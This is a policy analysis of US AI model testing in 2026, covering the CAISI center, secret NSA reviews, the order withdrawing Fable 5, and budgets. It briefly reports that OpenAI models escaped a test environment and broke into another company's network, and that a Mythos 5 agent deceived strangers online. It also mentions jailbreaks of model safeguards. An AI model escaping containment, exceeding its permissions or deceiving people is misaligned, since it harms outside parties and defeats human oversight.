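The order grew out of alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company held back from public release in April 2026 because it was so good at finding security flaws. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, such models can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders can fix them. Anthropic gave a preview to 150 cyber defense organizations so they could start on repairs. Trump's framework makes this arrangement a general procedure and adds a government review before it. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5-Cyber shortly before the order added to the worry in Washington.

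The draft officials prepared in May asked for 90 days of access. Trump rejected it hours before the planned signing ceremony, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Defense One reported that companies had complained of overregulation. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

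Sacks had a point about the pace of the industry. GPT-5.5 came out eleven weeks after Claude Opus 4.6, so a company that waited 90 days could have seen its new model overtaken before it went on sale. A wait that long would have been a strong reason not to join a voluntary scheme.

The cut probably affects testers less than its size would suggest. The UK institute's most thorough tests take several weeks, and private testers have had about a week with GPT-5.5 and three days with GPT-6 Astra. Thirty days would be generous by comparison, if companies really gave that much. Uplift studies, the slowest kind of test, are affected most.

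### The framework of August

Officials presented the finished framework at the White House on 4 August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The officials did not plan to publish it. Outsiders know about it through leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, collects many of them.

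The framework reportedly applies to closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit a version as close to launch as possible. Officials from several agencies run the review. While they do, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's employees have limited access to it.

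This last condition would add to earlier arrangements by limiting what a company does with a model internally before release. Such use has already proved dangerous. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network, and Nolan reported that an unreleased model was partly responsible. A month of restricted use would not have prevented the incident, though, because OpenAI's agents had started to coordinate during tests in early May, long before any launch review.

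Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. This makes little practical difference for Chinese models, because their developers would be unlikely to submit them and the center can download them after release. The omission matters more for American open-weight models. A check before release is most valuable for open-weight models because a company cannot recall downloaded weights after a bad result, whereas it can withdraw or repair a closed model. Some developers of open models also objected on commercial grounds, fearing that customers would prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval.

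### The instruction to the center

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials. It attributes the pause to growing concern that advanced models, including Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The center would continue testing models and working with other agencies.

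The report relied on unnamed sources, and the White House did not publish the instruction. A White House spokeswoman did not deny the report, telling the Journal only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort". Later events support the story. The center's results on American models disappeared from public view at about this time, and the Associated Press found in November that the center was no longer publishing its research.

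Rivalry between offices may also have played a part. The Journal reported that some officials believed Trump had given a new group the work the center was already doing, and it described the order as a win for Cairncross and for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. However, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that by 18 June Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A small center inside a standards agency was badly placed to defend its right to publish while two ambitious offices competed to lead on AI.

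In May, before the order, the Commerce Department removed a section about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The removal suggests that someone in the department was already uneasy about publicity for the center's work.

### What stopped

The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in the story ABC News carried, that the center "has stopped publishing its research". This is not literally true, because the center has published at least four documents since the instruction.

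| Date (2026) | Publication | Results for named models? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Yes, with American models for comparison |
| 23 July | Assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, with the UK institute | Yes, for hacking only |
| October | Practices for handling incidents with AI agents, with the NSA and CISA | No |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on uplift studies | No |

The publication of results about particular models ended in two stages, starting with American models. The center had long since stopped publishing full reports on them, so there was little left for the instruction to stop, but until spring 2026 some companies' safety reports still summarized its work. Transformer noted that the safety reports for Mythos 5, Fable 5 (the public version of Mythos 5) and GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the center. Nobody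 has said whether the instruction also covered what companies may write about the center's tests.

Reports on Chinese models continued for six weeks and then stopped as well. Perhaps officials had exempted them, since the models were public and the White House had asked for such evaluations in 2025. An exemption would explain why reports continued into July, but not why none appeared afterward, even when Z.ai released a much stronger GLM-5.3 in August. The center's director resigned in July, and the small office may have finished less work without a leader. The Associated Press is therefore right about model evaluations but wrong about guidance.

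The pause was meant to last while the government carried out the order. The framework was complete in early August, so the original reason for the pause had ended three months before the Associated Press story, unless officials count the classified testing as carrying out the order.

The GLM-5.2 report also contains figures that the instruction might seem to forbid. CAISI compared the Chinese model with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on nine benchmarks. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, Mythos Preview 66% and Opus 4.8 48%, though the margins of error for the first two overlap. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks, Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

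The comparison matters for the policy because the model that had alarmed officials in Washington was only about as good at one kind of hacking as a competitor already on sale, but clearly better at the kind that matters more to an attacker. The public learned this from the appendix of a report on a Chinese company, five weeks after the center had reportedly lost permission to publish its reviews.

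### The case for secrecy

The security argument for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. If the NSA tests a model against a real military network or an unpatched flaw in common software, a full report would reveal weaknesses to attackers. Test questions also lose their value once they are published. Institutes could also have to keep findings private to retain access to models, if the UK institute's unflattering findings were the reason Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from it.

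Critics of the new arrangement accept part of this. When Senator Ted Budd asked for publication, he praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and mentioned the risk that adversaries would steal American technology. A coalition that wanted the August framework released accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it.

Withholding scores is much harder to defend. In April, the UK institute published its result for Mythos Preview, including the model's success rate on expert-level hacking tasks. Foreign intelligence services can read the British posts to judge how dangerous American models are, so the US hides little from them by withholding its own scores.

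The results the center kept publishing in July don't fit the security argument either. Anyone can use an open-weight model for an attack, and no company can cut off access. Criminals who read that such a model is good at exploiting browser flaws learn which one to download. Defenders, who can't rely on a developer to fix the problem, also get a warning. If that benefit to defenders justified publishing these results, it is hard to see why it wouldn't justify publishing scores for American models, whose developers can still act on a warning.

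### Objections from Congress

The first objection came from a Republican, Budd (2026), who wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He argued that open findings help later researchers, and that the center's public work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. He wanted the NSA and the center to work together and asked that the center's research be published "to the extent possible". This was a modest request that left officials to decide what was possible, and he based it on helping American industry rather than on the public's right to know what the government had found.

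Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 August. He asked why officials had blocked the center's assessments, why the department had removed the web page on the testing agreements, and whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. He wanted answers by 1 September.

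Khanna conflated two separate changes. The center did stop publishing scores for agreement with Party talking points, as he complained, but it had already left them out of its 1 May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, more than a month before the instruction. Officials who wanted to hide American weaknesses would have had no reason to drop that test. His point about the inconsistency with the AI Action Plan was stronger, because in that plan the White House had told the center to publish such findings "as appropriate".

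The Associated Press story does not mention any answer to Congress, and the White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center. Garance Burke, who wrote the story, compared AI testing with car safety, where the federal highway safety agency crashes cars into walls, analyzes the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards. The comparison is fair on publication but not on the danger of the information, because crash data doesn't help anyone cause a crash.

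### Objections to the NSA's role

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a group that favors light regulation of technology, objected that a company cannot avoid the label by declining to share its model. The NSA applies it, he wrote, "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The label by itself obliges nobody to do anything, but if customers or other agencies learned of it, the company could not show that the label was wrong.

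Mingyan Liu developed the point in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Under the order, the NSA's director both sets the standard and rules on whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. A threshold set too low would waste developers' time, and one set too high would let a dangerous model pass without review.

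Liu proposed that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which work for the government under long-term agreements. These centers already have secure buildings and experience with the agencies involved, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wanted NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because outsiders can't currently tell why one bank or utility gets early access and another does not.

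The second proposal is easier to accept, because a list of qualifications for partners reveals nothing about a model. The first would probably improve the tests, but the assessors would be independent of the companies and less so of the NSA, whose work they would be checking. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which would choose the assessors and already pays many of them. Their reports would also be classified, so the public would have to trust their judgment too.

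The NSA may have interests of its own, because agencies that break into foreign networks can use a model that is good at hacking. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum directing officials to make the most advanced models broadly available to people working in national security, according to the Congressional Research Service. These interests are a reason to have someone else check the results too, though they don't mean that the NSA would misjudge a model.

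On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organizations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked Trump to release the secret August framework (ARI 2026). They argued that rules known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress could not write sensible legislation without seeing them. Representative Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of a bill to put oversight of frontier AI in civilian hands, told Fortune that oversight belonged in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The US center is such an agency, but it had never been required to publish. The 2024 agreements gave it access to models but, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, included no provision for telling the public about the tests.

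### Fixes and advice

After a bad result, testers usually talk to the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic both repaired weaknesses that government testers found in 2025, though neither company had to. Trump's June 2026 order did not change this, since it does not specify what happens if a covered model turns out to be dangerous during its 30 days.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies and testers whose AI agents misbehave. The center was one of its three authors. It defines an incident as a case in which agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker told them to take, and in doing so break the limits set for the task or escape human oversight. The practices include technical controls, monitoring, shutting down the activity, checking that the containment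 works before restarting, and telling the people affected.

This is advice about loss of control, which Lutnick had left out of the center's duties in 2025. The UK institute's accident in July, when an agent running on Mythos 5 deceived strangers on the open internet, would fall within the definition. The ninth practice is to notify the government, and the tenth is to share information with the public. The center is recommending that companies be more open than it currently is about its own results on their models, though officials elsewhere made that decision for it.

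### The order against Fable 5

The US government took its harshest step so far in response to a model's dangers on 12 June 2026, three days after the news about the center's reports. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards intended to block help with hacking and biology. The Commerce Department then used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

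Officials cited a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that it had turned up only minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could produce the same behavior. Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding". The department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. The negotiations were not public.

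If Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately, it was a weak reason for the order. The UK institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so if a narrow one justified withdrawal, every leading model would have to be withdrawn. The department may have reasoned that Mythos 5 was so much more capable than its rivals that even a small gap in its safeguards was serious. Without a published assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether the department reasoned this way or whether it was right.

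The center had little to do with the decision. Lutnick, whose department includes the center, signed the letter. Transformer attributed the outcome to a struggle for influence among people close to the president and found the center "only peripherally involved". The center's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. The center also seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline, and afterwards Fall held technical meetings with the company and officials. Axios gives Lutnick a larger role than Transformer does and reports that Amazon had taken concerns about safety at Anthropic to Bessent. Neither account traces the order to a finding by the center.

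The government acted drastically against a model that its own testers had probably examined, and apparently did so without relying on them. This weakens the hope that better testing leads to better decisions. It also casts doubt on whether the center's change of purpose had much effect here, since a "Safety Institute" with the same staff and the same place in the Commerce Department would have had no more say.

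### A voluntary scheme after Fable 5

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, and limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July the administration reportedly cleared a broad release. The center was at most peripheral to this decision too.

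In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner concluded from these two cases that the framework is voluntary in name only. He argued that OpenAI could hardly refuse a request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank on the other side of politics, reached a similar conclusion. Conner allowed that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate, and he wanted Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

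Conner also saw a stark contradiction between the Fable 5 order and the ban on licensing that Trump had signed ten days earlier. That is fair politically, but the legal contradiction is less clear. Trump wrote only that nothing in that one section authorizes licensing, and he left the departments' existing legal powers, including export control, unchanged. The June order therefore offered companies less reassurance than it seemed to.

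Five Democratic senators asked for clear rules in a letter of 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026). Their nine questions included which officials judge a model's risk, what the center's role is, how a company can rebut a finding, and how the government distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They warned that customers who could lose an American model overnight would turn to Chinese ones, and noted that the share price of a Chinese developer on the US trade blacklist had roughly doubled after Anthropic's models became unavailable. The rise is suggestive, but the developer, evidently Z.ai, had also released its strongest model that week.

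### The September accord

On 29 September, the day he ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence", Trump brought technology executives to the White House to sign a voluntary safety pact. Six companies signed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

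The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is not binding. Its four layers include internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reported that the companies promised to stress-test their systems regularly and bring in independent evaluators to examine new abilities. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

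The promise of outside evaluators is the most useful part for testing because it could bring independent scrutiny to Meta, which has no testing agreement with the center. But the company would choose and pay its evaluators, an arrangement that the Federation of American Scientists had already criticized.

Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". ABC News reported that by 8 November his administration had not said how it would monitor this.

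## Money, staff and leadership

A government needs its own specialists to check whether companies keep promises like those in the September accord, and the US center has few. It has about an eighth of the UK institute's money and has had no permanent director since July 2026.

### The budgets

The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in the story that ABC News carried, that the US center's budget was $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British institute's. The published budgets support that ratio. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, which ended that September, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center may have received less. DSIT (2025), the science department that then housed the British institute, planned to give it £60 million in 2026/27, or about $80 million.

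| Period | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Initial £100 million for the Taskforce, not an annual budget | Founded in November |
| 2025/26 | £66 million | Up to $10 million |
| 2026/27 | £60 million | $10 million a year, according to the AP |
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year, planned | $20 million a year if a House bill becomes law and Congress provides the money |

The larger sums in press reports cover several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for the institute in June 2025, which is the same £60 million a year for four years. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives £360 million in government backing, which must also be a total over several years, though the sums in the table add up to £406 million.

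The British government settled this money four months after it renamed the institute, so the institute did not lose its funding in the turn to security. But the £60 million planned for 2029/30 is 9% less than the £66 million for 2025/26, and will buy about 16% less if prices rise 2% a year. DSIT described the money as enough "to maintain current operations". That is a modest aim when models improve every few months and the tests that can still challenge them take longer to run.

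### People and computers

AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in all, so one of the two figures is probably imprecise. Employees other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000). Many turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies, and some call the job a "tour of duty". If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the budget. Pensions, taxes and the other teams add to that, but the institute must still have a good deal left for computing, contractors and its research grants, which it says total more than £15 million.

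The UK institute also has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. They are most useful for testing open-weight models, which the institute can run itself.

The center's headcount is not public. The AP called the center "tiny" and mentioned departures without giving a number. If each employee costs the top British salary plus half as much again for benefits and overheads, about $290,000, a $10 million budget would pay for roughly 34 people and nothing else. If a third of the money went on computing and contractors, the rest would pay for about 23. The true figure could be higher if NIST pays some staff from its general budget.

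The center makes up for this by borrowing experts from other agencies, but some of those agencies have shrunk. CISA, which helped test o1 in 2024, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The White House has proposed cutting CISA's budget by another $700 million. The NSA escaped deep cuts but lost leaders in 2025 in what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge. Both agencies must now also build the classified tests that Trump ordered in June.

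### What an evaluation costs

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations in the 20 months since its first agreements with developers. A constant budget of $10 million a year would come to about $17 million over that period, or at most about $420,000 per evaluation. The real average must be lower, because the budget also paid for work on standards, guidance and the consortium.

The UK institute tested more than 30 systems in its first two years. At £60 million a year, that comes to £4 million (about $5.3 million) per system, nearly 13 times the American figure. The ratio is a poor measure of how thorough the tests were, because the British figure includes spending on grants, alignment research and surveys of the public, and the American figure leaves out the time of specialists whom other agencies pay. The institute also counted systems, whereas the center counted evaluations,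 and several evaluations could cover one system.

The cost of computing probably doesn't limit the number of tests. In its July comparison of open and closed models, the UK institute put the cost of running Opus 4.6 at about $15 per hacking task, at advertised prices. Running 70 such tasks five times each would cost about $5,300. Longer tasks cost much more, but even at ten times that price, two evaluations a month would cost $1.3 million a year, about an eighth of the US institute's budget. Automation also lets testers do more in the same time. The New York Times watched four of the UK institute's experts break a chatbot's safeguards with a program that sent thousands of prompts until the chatbot gave instructions for making anthrax.

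A skilled staff of 20 or 30 cannot do much probing by hand if it finishes two evaluations a month and also tests Chinese models. The figures don't show which American models were tested thoroughly, or whether quality fell as the number of evaluations rose.

### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center, and then replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction. Mitchell's sources placed the change during his onboarding. The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. The Hill also blamed his ties to the company and reported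 that the White House pushed him out four days after he started, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

Anthropic was fighting the administration at the time. It had refused to drop contract terms that limited the Pentagon's use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk". A federal judge later ruled the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center. The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so the administration seems to have trusted the company's model with intelligence work in the same month that it rejected a director for having worked there.

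The decision reflects a fair concern that a director could favour a former employer over its rivals. The UK institute has dealt with similar conflicts without excluding people. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. The reported objection to Burns was to his old job, so he could not resolve it by selling a stake, as Hogarth did. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a rule against their former staff would exclude many of the people who know most about testing them.

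Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took the job instead. He resigned on 20 July, after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, and a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026). A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department did not describe it as temporary in April, when it announced Fall as "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. He resigned five weeks after the Fable 5 order, but no public evidence connects the two.

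Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. He had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, and he kept that job. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but had not done so sixteen weeks later, when the AP published its story. Raman's double role gives the center an indirect say in the classified tests, because officials must consult the department about them through NIST's director, but he also has to run the rest of NIST.

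The UK institute also had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, at least until May. He was formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, but he worked alongside a chair, a chief technology officer and a chief scientist who had all been at the institute since at least 2024. The US center has had no such visible continuity in its leadership.

### Closer to the White House

The center's influence in Washington was declining by the summer. PYMNTS reported that the White House did not name the center among the agencies involved when it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. The White House had no clear lead on AI after David Sacks left his post as AI czar in March. Trump did not fill that gap until October, when he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

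That month the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The administration did not name the officials. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI. The AP's November story about staff reporting informally to an unnamed White House office probably describes the same change, but it is unclear whether the formal move has happened.

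The arrangement also predates October. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, around the time of the dispute over Burns. If so, the White House was already helping to run the center in June, when officials, reportedly including Cairncross, told it to pause its public reports.

Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in charge of such powerful technology. The center was never fully independent, since it has always answered to a commerce secretary whom the president appoints. But the critics' fear of altered findings is more serious now that the center has stopped publishing its scores. Outsiders can no longer compare them with the UK institute's results on the same models, which could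 have exposed a doctored figure.

Some hope the move will bring the center prominence and money, and they have a good argument on prominence. The government withdrew Fable 5 and delayed GPT-5.6 with little input from its own testers, and officials who work beside Kratsios and Cairncross would be harder to ignore. But Congress sets the center's budget, so the new reporting line won't bring more money unless the White House asks for it.

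The UK institute has moved closer to its head of government as well. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded DSIT, and the institute is to become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Ministers answered questions about this in Parliament, while the American change became known through unnamed officials. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that such reorganizations take 12 months, the time it takes to produce three generations of frontier models. Ruth Anderson, answering for the government, confirmed the budget of the main research funding body but, in Computer Weekly's account, gave no figure for the institute. Before it was disbanded, DSIT had promised the £60 million a year but said that its figures were only a guide.

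### Bids in Congress

A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish the US center in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI that it used at the time. A statute would make it harder for a later secretary to abolish the center or change its duties by press release, but it would protect the center's findings only if Congress also required the center to publish them.

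The bill authorizes $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The full amount would be a quarter of the UK institute's budget. Obernolte called it "insufficient" for the center's many responsibilities and proposed $100 million, which would have exceeded the UK institute's budget. He also proposed removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. He withdrew both amendments, conceding that nobody yet knew how much money the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill, and promised to settle the number later.

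Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a wider draft law that would combine the center's legal status with safety rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. This could give the center a stronger mandate than his own bill would, but it is also riskier, because members who want to protect their states' laws might vote against all of it.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to the AP. The company could benefit, since a competent federal tester could spare it from differing state requirements, and voluntary testing is less of a threat to it than regulation. The center needs the money regardless, and fees or donations from developers would compromise its independence in a way that public funding would not. The Brennan Center goes further than OpenAI and argues that Congress, the only branch that can establish and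 fund an independent testing authority, might also give that authority the power to license advanced models.
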